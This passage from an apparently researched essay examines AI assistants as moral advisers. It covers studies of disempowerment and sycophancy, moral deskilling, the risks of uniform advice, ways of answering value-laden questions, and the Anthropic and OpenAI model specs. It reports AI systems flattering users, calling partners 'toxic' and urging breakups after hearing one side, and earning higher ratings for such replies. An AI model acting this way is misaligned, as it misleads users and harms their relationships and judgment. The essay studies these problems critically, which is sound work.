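*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. The researchers used Claude models to rate each conversation for three risks: that the user would come to believe something false, make value judgments that were not really her own, or act against her values. They call these outcomes disempowerment, and they mostly measured the potential for it because a transcript rarely reveals what a user values. For value judgments, they rated the potential as moderate if a user regularly asked the AI to rule on right and wrong, and severe if she systematically handed her moral judgment over to it.

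Each of the three risks was severe in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

In some of these conversations, the AI acted as a moral arbiter. It called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", assigned percentages of blame for quarrels, and told users to leave, though it had heard only one side. Users repeatedly asked whether they were wrong and seldom challenged the answers. Some seem to have ended relationships because of them.

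The researchers found no case in that week's conversations of a user who had ended up with value judgments that weren't their own. But they could detect one only if the user said so in the same conversation, and people whose values had changed without their noticing would have no reason to. They found users who had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, or about one in 5,500. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that the AI wrote and immediately regretted it, and one summary of these cases includes the phrase "it wasn't me".

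In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This could be a problem if developers train models to earn such ratings, but when Sharma and colleagues tested one model of the kind developers use to score replies during training, it neither strongly favoured nor strongly penalised disempowering replies. Moderate and severe cases also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, as requests for verdicts did in the chat histories described earlier, but the researchers can't say why.

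An optimist could read the ratings differently, since Tom and Sara would also have given a thumbs-up to the friend who told them whether they could fairly ask his parents for money. The researchers say that deference is not in itself disempowering, but they also hold that people must discover their values for themselves, and on their scale they count regular requests for moral verdicts as a risk even if the verdicts are good. Robert, who is trying to unlearn the sexism he grew up with, would count as at risk if he regularly asked an assistant to correct him. The study is better evidence of how often people ask an AI to settle moral questions than of how often this harms them.

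### Apologies and friendships

An assistant that wrongly takes the user's side can also harm the person she has quarrelled with. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, people read about a quarrel from the forum Am I the Asshole and imagined being the narrator, whom the forum's readers had judged to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what the narrator had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with an AI that either approved or disapproved of their actions.

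When the AI approved of how people had behaved in a real quarrel, they rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were one and a half to three times as large in the imagined quarrels. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those whose conduct the AI had disapproved of apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose conduct it had approved of.

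The experiments had no neutral AI, so they can't show whether approval made people stubborn or disapproval made them contrite. The researchers left out a neutral AI because people tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one among 1,099 people. One conversation with the sycophantic AI about a conflict did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The two teams measured different things, but this result suggests that disapproval explains part of the gap in apologies.

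Being less willing to apologise also isn't always bad. Some people in the third experiment may have been right about their quarrel and owed no apology. The imagined quarrels are better evidence of harm, since readers with no stake in them had found the narrator at fault.

Ibrahim and colleagues also studied repeated use in a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. Participants had 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, except for a control group that had none. Users of the sycophantic AI were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They were also nearly as inclined to take a personal question to the AI as to close friends and family, but they spent no less time with other people.

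These effects are small, and the researchers had chosen topics where uncritical support was likely to matter, such as ending a friendship. The comparison is also between two kinds of AI, so it doesn't show that people who use an assistant have worse friendships than people who don't. Still, three weeks is a short time, and when another 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

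Friends and relatives would normally catch some of a flattering assistant's mistakes. But in another of the team's experiments, people who had just talked to the sycophantic AI felt more strongly that they had discussed the matter enough, and expected that it would take more effort for a friend or relative to understand them. If Leila's assistant agrees that her father belongs in a home, she may not ask her brother, who knows that their father is terrified of the idea.

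Even when an assistant's advice is good, having it write the message too may harm a relationship. Danaher, in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, discusses the philosopher Evan Selinger's view that some messages are valuable because the sender was thinking about the other person when she wrote them. Selinger also objects that automated messages are deceptive. Danaher answers that a person can mean every word of a message that she arranged for software to send later. By that reasoning, Rosa's apology to Ben isn't deceptive if she agrees with what it says. But Ben may also have wanted a sign that she had thought about him for ten minutes, and he can't get that from a text she may have spent ten seconds on. He might understandably mind, and an experiment could show how many people do.

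### Moral skill

The philosopher Shannon Vallor argued in 2015 that new technology could cause moral deskilling. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People learn to notice what a situation requires, and to respond well, by practising.
2. A technology that takes over moral decisions takes away the practice.
3. Practical wisdom and the other virtues depend on these skills.
4. So people who hand over enough decisions may lose the basis of good character, or never acquire it.

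Vallor compares this loss of moral skill to what happened to skilled machinists when automated tools took over their work. She doesn't think the loss is inevitable, since people could also design technology that gives them more practice. Covaci objects to repeated deference on similar grounds, but Vallor's argument extends to children and teenagers, who might rely on an assistant before they have any moral skill to lose.

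Danaher assesses the writer Nicholas Carr's more general worry that automation weakens people's minds. Carr cites an experiment in which people solved a logic puzzle about ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river. People whose software showed the allowed moves were faster at first, but those without this help eventually solved the puzzle more efficiently. Eight months later, they also remembered better how to solve it.

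Danaher accepts that people probably get worse at tasks they hand over, but he denies that this is always a loss. His bank's software tracks his spending, so he no longer tries to do it in his head, and he saves more money than before. He proposes that people should probably avoid AI help when the task is valuable in itself, losing the ability would affect much of their lives, and the help has only slight practical benefits.

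Danaher leaves moral advice aside in that paper, but his rule is easy to apply to it. Moral judgment plausibly meets the first two conditions. Whether it meets the third depends on the person and the question. Peter, who can't spot sexism, gains a lot from a reliable adviser, so under the rule he needn't avoid one. Leila gains little by asking how to word a birthday card to her father.

Moral skill is also harder to do without than budgeting skill. Leila can ask an assistant whether her father should move in, but when he says something cruel at dinner, she has to answer him without asking it. She also needs moral skill to notice when the assistant is wrong.

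None of this shows that people lose moral skill by consulting an AI. The experiments on moral advice measured what participants concluded, not how well they could later judge new cases without help. The closest evidence comes from outside ethics. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) let high-school students in Turkey practise mathematics with GPT-4. These students solved more practice problems than students who never had access, but did 17% worse than them in a later exam taken without GPT-4. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

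Danaher reports a similar distinction that the complexity scientist David Krakauer draws between an abacus and a calculator. Skilled abacus users can still do sums without the abacus because they have learned to picture it, while calculator users are no better at arithmetic than before. Rosa used her assistant like an abacus when she worked through the photographer's case, and like a calculator when she sent the apology it wrote.

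The comparison with mathematics may overstate or understate how much reliance weakens moral judgment. A student learns from the exam that she was wrong, but someone who makes moral decisions alone may repeat the same mistake for decades without realizing it. Good advice could give that person the feedback needed to learn from practice. To test this, researchers could randomly assign people to spend several months with an assistant that gives verdicts, one that mainly asks questions, or no assistant. They could then give everyone new, messy cases to judge without help and compare how well each group notices what matters.

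### When millions ask the same adviser

Imagine that 1,000 people face the same yes-or-no moral question and that every available adviser has an 85% chance of being right. The expected number of people who get bad advice is 150, whether they all ask different friends or all ask one assistant. The possible outcomes are very different:

| | 1,000 friends with independent errors | One assistant that answers everyone alike |
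|---|---|---|
| People who get bad advice | Nearly always between 120 and 180 | None, or all 1,000 |
| Chance that most people get good advice | Almost 100% | 85% |

If a friend and an AI assistant are equally likely to give bad advice, nobody has a selfish reason to prefer the friend. But when people ask different friends, those who get bad advice will probably meet others who got better advice and can argue with them. If everyone gets the same wrong answer from the same assistant, their agreement will look like confirmation.

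Real advisers fall between these extremes. Friends in one town may share a prejudice, so their errors are not independent. Assistants don't give everyone the same answer either. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva retold stories from another point of view, models changed about a quarter of their verdicts. Random variation of this kind makes errors differ between users, but a bias from training, such as a preference for inaction, may affect the advice everyone gets.

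Sycophancy also works against uniformity. An assistant that tells each user she is right makes people more confident in their opinions but leaves those opinions as different as before. A developer that stops its assistant from flattering users may therefore make it better for each of them while giving its own choices about values more influence over everyone.

That influence could matter even if it is too weak for anyone to notice. Suppose a country is evenly divided on a policy and people's views follow a bell curve. If an assistant moved everyone's view a tenth of a standard deviation in the policy's favor, support would rise from 50% to 54%. Lyu and colleagues produced differences several times that size on their dilemmas, using two versions of one model. They ask who should decide which principles such models follow.

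Danaher gives several reasons not to exaggerate this danger. Concentrated power over people's values isn't new, since the Church had a pervasive influence over ordinary Europeans' choices for centuries. Modern software also adapts to each user's preferences, people can choose other tools, and a few well-known companies are easier to hold to account than many obscure ones. The last reason is the least reassuring about values, because the public can punish a company for an exposed scandal but can't complain about a change it hasn't noticed. Participants in the trolley experiments didn't realise how much ChatGPT had influenced them.

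Uniformity is also worse in some matters than in others. Nobody should regret universal agreement that slavery is wrong. Moral disagreement is valuable mainly because it helps people find mistakes, as Knutzen argues. But variety of taste is enjoyable in itself, so losing it would be bad even if everyone ended up liking excellent things.

There is some evidence of such a loss in creative work. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had about 300 people write very short stories and let some of them get ideas from GPT-4. Readers found the stories with AI ideas more creative and better written, particularly when the writer was less creative, but those stories were also more alike. If Evelyn and other poets accept an assistant's suggestions, each may write a better poem, but the magazine that prints them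 may be duller. The experiment measured what people wrote, not what they came to like, so it doesn't show that AI narrows taste.

Assistants could also make people's views and tastes more varied. Someone in a small town can ask for the best case for a view that none of her neighbours hold, or for films from a country she has never thought about. In Zhu and Lazar's study, models listed many considerations that philosophers had missed, so they seem well suited to this. But people seldom ask for other perspectives, and hearing them may not be enough. The neutral AI in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study was designed to present several points of view, but its users ended up no more intellectually humble than those whose AI had agreed with them.

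## How assistants should answer value-laden questions

Omar's friend Dan runs a small removals firm. One evening Dan tells him that he has left about $40,000 in cash payments off his tax returns over the past three years. Omar asks an AI assistant whether he should report him. The assistant could answer in at least five ways:

| Form | What Omar might read |
|---|---|
| Bare verdict | Don't report him yet. Talk to him first. |
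| Verdict with reasons | Talk to him first. Everyone who pays tax is covering for Dan, so this isn't only his business. But he can probably still correct his returns, which would put things right without a prosecution. If he refuses, you have a much stronger reason to report him. |
| Map of considerations | For reporting: other people pay their share, and Dan may go on cheating. Against: he told you in confidence, and a prosecution could ruin his family. It also matters whether his staff lose out. |
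| Questions | What would you think of Dan if he had taken the $40,000 from a neighbour? What do you hope would happen if you reported him? |
| Example | A woman learned that her brother was still collecting their dead father's pension. She gave him a month to own up and offered to go with him. |

### What each answer gives Omar and what it costs

The bare verdict suits an optimist best. If the assistant judges such cases better than Omar does, he gets the benefit in two sentences and can't mistake the answer for his own thinking. But with only a verdict, he couldn't tell Dan why he was giving him a chance, or notice that the assistant had assumed Dan has no employees. A verdict can also help someone who doesn't follow it. *LLMs as Oracles*, by Cheng and colleagues, mentions research in which people's reactions to a coin flip reflected what they had already preferred. If Omar is disappointed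 to read that he shouldn't report Dan yet, he has learned something about his own view. This works better with a coin, because nobody thinks a coin flip shows which choice is right.

Adding reasons should satisfy Hills as well, because Omar can check them against what he knows about Dan. But in the experiments on moral advice, arguments added little or nothing to the effect of a verdict, so the reasons may only make Omar feel that he is thinking when he is deferring. The last sentence of the reasoned reply is probably the most useful part, because Omar learns from it what would change the answer. If Dan laughs at the idea of correcting his returns, Omar can work out the new answer without asking again. The assistant could also wait to give its verdict until Omar has responded to its reasons. The experiments did not test either of these changes.

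Models are good at mapping considerations, since even small ones listed most of the points that philosophers thought relevant to a dilemma. A map also leaves the weighing to Omar, so he is less likely to adopt the developer's priorities than if he were given an answer. An optimist will object that he may be bad at weighing. Susan, who makes excuses for her friends, could read that Dan's staff may lose out and still conclude that people shouldn't report their friends.

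The philosophers Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed an assistant that works mainly by asking questions, as Socrates did. As Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) describe it in *Rage against the authority machines*, the assistant wouldn't start from a fixed set of values. It would ask Omar why he thinks what he thinks, whether that is his last reason, and what he means by a word such as "loyal". It would also supply facts, point out contradictions and signs of bias, and describe how other people had acted in similar situations. Omar would practice the abilities that Hills lists, and so would people who consult the assistant every week, the habit that worries Covaci.

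Asking questions can also make an assistant's verdict more accurate. Suppose that 20% of people who send a message like Omar's leave out a fact that reverses the right answer, such as Dan having already called an accountant. An assistant that answers immediately will be wrong for all of them, even if it judges every case perfectly as described. If asking one question reveals the missing fact half the time, the error rate falls from 20% to 10%.

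Answering with questions takes time and patience. Someone who asks for advice and gets "Why? And why?" may reasonably feel that the adviser is dodging. A question can also imply a verdict. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai give the example of asking a diner whether she is sure she wants the steak instead of the vegan pizza. The question about the neighbour pushes Omar towards reporting Dan in much the same way.

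### Inspiration and authority

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai support the Socratic assistant because they want artificial moral advisers to be "inspiration machines" rather than "authority machines". An authority machine gives users directives to follow, while an inspiration machine gives them something to think about, such as a question, a piece of moral theory, or even a claim about what to do, as long as they treat it as something to test. So the wording of an answer doesn't determine which kind of machine Omar is using, because he could examine the reasoned verdict as an argument or take a question as an order.

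The story about the woman and her brother is a clear example of inspiration, because it contains no verdict on Dan. Omar has to see the likeness himself, and he may find an option he hadn't considered, such as setting a deadline and offering to help. He doesn't have to trust the assistant to learn from the story, so its track record matters much less. In one of the paper's examples, a man jokes whenever he meets his colleague that she has messed up her statistics. One day the joke makes her think back over her draft, and she finds a real mistake.

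Landes, Voinea and Uszkai acknowledge that people can learn this way only as far as their own patience, knowledge and abilities allow. Peter could read a dozen stories about sexism without noticing that one of them resembled his own household. The assistant also influences Omar by choosing the story. If it had described a man who reported his business partner and saved the staff's pensions, Omar might have picked up the phone. If Omar takes an invented story for a real one, the assistant has misled him.

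The paper's main argument for inspiration is about motives. By its definition, something enhances people morally only if it makes them more motivated to do what is right for its own sake. People who merely followed a machine's directives would be no better after losing it than they were before they had it. This is a fair test of moral improvement, but the paper reports no experiment showing that questions or examples pass it. Dishaw's hedge fund manager could probably answer every Socratic question about medicine prices and still raise the price. The test also doesn't measure whether people do the right thing in the meantime, which matters a great deal to Dan's employees.

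Designers would also find it hard in practice to get users to take an inspiration machine seriously enough to think about what it offers, but not so seriously that they simply believe it.

### Whether a short story is good

Evelyn has also written a short story about a locksmith who has to open his dead brother's flat. She gives it to an assistant and asks whether it is good.

| Form | What Evelyn might read |
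|---|---|
| Bare verdict | It's good, but it isn't ready to send out. |
| Verdict with reasons | It isn't ready. The search of the flat is tense, but your last page explains what the unopened letters have already shown. |
| Map of considerations | The search is tense and the dialogue is quick. The last page states the theme openly, which some readers like and others find heavy. |
| Questions | Where did you start skimming when you reread it? What does the reader learn on the last page that she didn't know before? |
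| Example | In Ernest Hemingway's "Hills Like White Elephants", a couple argue about an abortion that neither of them names. Read it, then reread your ending. |

The bare verdict is less useful to Evelyn than to Omar because it would fit almost any draft, she has good reason to suspect flattery, and she usually isn't making a decision that depends on it. The reason the assistant gave about the last page is more useful, because she can cover the page and see whether the story works without it. If it does, she has judged the ending for herself, and it doesn't matter whether the assistant has ever enjoyed a story.

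The map allows for differences between readers, but it could also be a polite way of hiding criticism. If the assistant would pick the version without the last page whenever it was asked to compare the two, Evelyn would want to know. The questions fit Nguyen's view because they send Evelyn back to the story, though she may be too fond of it to notice where she skims.

An example works well in art because Evelyn can experience it directly. But an assistant that recommends Hemingway to everyone who explains too much will help produce many stories with similar endings. It could reduce this risk by asking Evelyn which writers she loves and choosing one of them. If she admires novelists who explain everything, she might do better to write a richer last page than to cut it.

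### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

In the January 2026 version of Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues set a stricter standard of honesty than most people keep. Claude shouldn't tell even a white lie about an unwanted present, or create a false impression through selective emphasis. One reason, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, is that Claude's position and influence make honesty "even more crucial" than it is for a person. Anthropic says the document also advises Claude on balancing honesty with compassion. So if Evelyn's story isn't ready, Claude may tell her gently but may not pretend that it's ready.

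On divisive questions such as the ethics of abortion, Askell and colleagues want Claude to give balanced information and, like a judge or civil servant, generally not volunteer an opinion. If someone asks directly, Claude may decline to share its view while acknowledging that it has one. They intend this reticence mainly for questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is unclear, and they warn against false balance elsewhere. They also ask Claude not to flatter people or encourage them to rely on it in ways they wouldn't endorse on reflection.

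OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) makes neutrality a broader default. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should generally describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. OpenAI reasons that forming opinions is central to people's autonomy and identity, and that an assistant should help humanity rather than shape it. But when there is no real moral ambiguity, the model should answer plainly, for example that slavery is wrong, or that it would be acceptable to misgender one person to prevent a nuclear war.

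OpenAI's October 2025 text also gives sample replies to someone who is wondering whether a relationship is over. OpenAI approves of one that invites the person to think back to when their feelings began to change, and rejects one that tells them to move on. It wants the assistant to avoid flattery and be a "trusted and firm sounding board" that is willing to disagree. An earlier version, quoted in *Enterprise Sycophancy* (2026), says the assistant may "politely push back" instead of agreeing to everything. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describes changes made after October 2025 concerning teenagers, unsupported premises and the model's limits, but mentions none to the default on moral questions.

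The two companies differ on at least three points that matter to someone deciding whether to defer:

- OpenAI's default of neutrality seems to cover Omar's question, so ChatGPT should probably give him a map. Anthropic's reticence is mainly about divisive public issues, so Claude has more room to tell him what it thinks.
- Asked whether it believes in affirmative action, an OpenAI model may reply that it has no opinions on the subject. Claude may acknowledge a view and keep it private. Whatever counts as having an opinion, a user who hears that a model has none may wrongly assume that its answers don't favour either side.
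- OpenAI lets developers who build on its models override neutrality and even honesty with explicit instructions, within its usage policies. In one of its examples, a developer makes the model argue against affirmative action, and the user may not know why. Anthropic lets businesses give Claude a persona or limit its topics, but treats honesty as close to an absolute rule.

Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rule against sycophancy among the defaults that users can also override. A user could therefore ask for only praise, which does no harm if they remember asking for it.

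The sycophancy tests showed that models from both companies often fall short of the aims set out in these documents. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests to measure how well OpenAI's models follow the Spec.

### When balance misleads

Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether she is overreacting to a partner who reads her messages, keeps her wages and decides whom she may see. The assistant should tell her plainly that she isn't and that nobody should treat her this way, then help her find people who can support her safely. A balanced list of considerations would suggest that this is an open question, and a series of questions might be worse if she has already spent years doubting herself.

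A plain answer has its own risk, because the assistant has heard only one side, as Claude had when it called users' partners "toxic". The assistant can reduce this risk by judging the conduct the woman describes rather than her partner's whole character. If he does what she describes, it is wrong, and the assistant can say so without hearing his side.

Balanced answers can also steer people. OpenAI illustrates balance with the question of whether to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder. The reply it approves mentions that adoption can save a life and that a reputable breeder offers a dog with known traits. The reply it rejects as too moralistic also mentions that some breeders put profit before the animals' welfare. That may be the strongest moral consideration in the choice, and someone who read only the approved reply might never think of it. OpenAI counts selective omission of viewpoints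 as a way of steering users, so by its own standard, the approved reply isn't neutral just because its tone is pleasant.

Even a complete list of considerations can mislead if it gives a trivial point the same space as a decisive one. The assistant can avoid this by saying which considerations usually matter most and which missing fact would settle the question. This comes close to giving a verdict, but the user can see the reasoning behind it.

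### Users who want a verdict

Refusing to give a verdict to an adult who has asked for one can be condescending. Omar may have been thinking about Dan for weeks and want to hear what someone else would do. If the assistant gives its opinion, he can argue with it.

Cheng and colleagues tested ways to make models give fewer verdicts. They counted an answer as a verdict if it supplied the interpretation, decision or message itself. Advising someone to do a PhD counted, even with good evidence, while giving information about PhD programmes didn't. When they added a note to the request saying that the user wanted to work the matter out for herself, all seven models they tested gave fewer verdicts.

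When the models had to guess the user's goal, three commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, guessed 49–58% of the time that she wanted a fast answer. Four smaller open models guessed this 8% of the time or less. Retraining the open models on examples that favoured answers without verdicts worked about as well as the note.

Automated quality ratings fell as verdicts became rarer, partly because the retrained models asked more clarifying questions. When 200 people compared the original and retrained models' answers, they preferred the originals, but they chose the retrained models' answers when asked which would better help them develop their own interpretation. Only 6 of the 52 people who shared their chat histories leaned towards wanting an AI to tell them what to do.

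A developer that trains its assistant on people's immediate preferences may therefore give them more verdicts than they would want on reflection. This doesn't show that assistants should withhold verdicts from everyone. The researchers measured how people rated the answers, not whether they went on to decide better or understand more. For now, the best policy is probably to let the user choose. If Omar asks only for an opinion, the assistant can give it and say in a sentence what it depends on. If he says he wants to think the matter through, it should hold its opinion back until he asks.

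### Choosing a form

No single form is best for every question, because the optimists' and pessimists' concerns carry different weight in different cases. These are reasonable starting points:

| Situation | How to answer | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone may soon come to serious harm | Verdict first, with one reason | Argument only |
| The facts given make the answer clear | Verdict on the conduct described, with the deciding reason | Tests show that models often soften or drop such verdicts to suit the user |
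| Informed people disagree because their values differ | Map of considerations, with a view only on request | Models list considerations well, but the benefit to users is untested |
| The user's own values should decide | Questions, then what her answers imply | Argument, and some tests of whether models can adapt |
| The user often asks similar questions | Her own verdict first, then comments | Hints protected learning in mathematics, but nobody has shown this for moral skill |
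| The user asks about her own creative work | Comments on particular passages, with comparisons | An instruction to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy on everyday subjects, not fiction |

Urgency should usually override the other considerations. If Omar asks for advice while his friend, who has had six beers, is looking for his car keys, the assistant should tell Omar to stop his friend from driving and leave questions about friendship and interference for later.

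High stakes are harder to handle when there is time to think. By Enoch's argument, the risk of wronging someone gives Omar more reason to follow a better judge. But a mistaken verdict also does more damage when the stakes are high, and he doesn't know how reliable the assistant is on questions like his. The assistant should therefore work harder to find missing facts and encourage him to consult someone who knows the people involved. When little is at stake for anyone else, it can leave more of the decision to him, even if he may choose badly.

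Sometimes the relevant values belong to someone other than the user. A daughter deciding whether doctors should keep treating her unconscious mother needs to think about what her mother would have wanted. An assistant that asked only about the daughter's values would answer the wrong question, even if it respected her autonomy. It should ask what her mother said and did when she was well, and set out the considerations without choosing for the family.

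When the user's own values should decide, the assistant must be able to reason from values its training may not favour. Snoswell and colleagues found that only 13 of the 69 studies they surveyed tested whether people could adjust a model's moral outlook through instructions.

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai raise a further objection to advisers that work from values the user entered earlier, as Giubilini and Savulescu's would. People tend to think their values are better than other people's, and may feel that their moral work is done once they have set up the adviser. Landes and colleagues are more hopeful about a later proposal by Giubilini and colleagues, a "digital ethical twin" that infers a person's changing values from her past decisions and shows them to her. Leila might be surprised to learn that she has put her career first in every decision for three years. She could then change her priorities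 or acknowledge them.

Omar's question isn't urgent, he has asked only once, and other people have a stake in the answer. The assistant should first ask whether he is sure the income was taxable, whether Dan has employees who lose out, and whether Omar has any professional duty to report him, as an accountant might. If nothing unusual emerges, it can recommend talking to Dan, explaining that this gives Dan a chance to repay the money and that a refusal would strengthen the case for reporting him. It should also give the best objection to its advice, that a warning gives Dan time to hide the evidence. Omar knows Dan and can judge how likely that is.

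If Evelyn asks an assistant about her story and the magazine's deadline is tonight, it should tell her whether to send it. Otherwise, it can ask what the last page adds and suggest another ending for comparison. If this is the tenth story she has brought, the assistant should ask her to mark the weakest page before it comments. If she keeps marking pages that it would not have flagged, and other readers agree with her, she should rely on it less.
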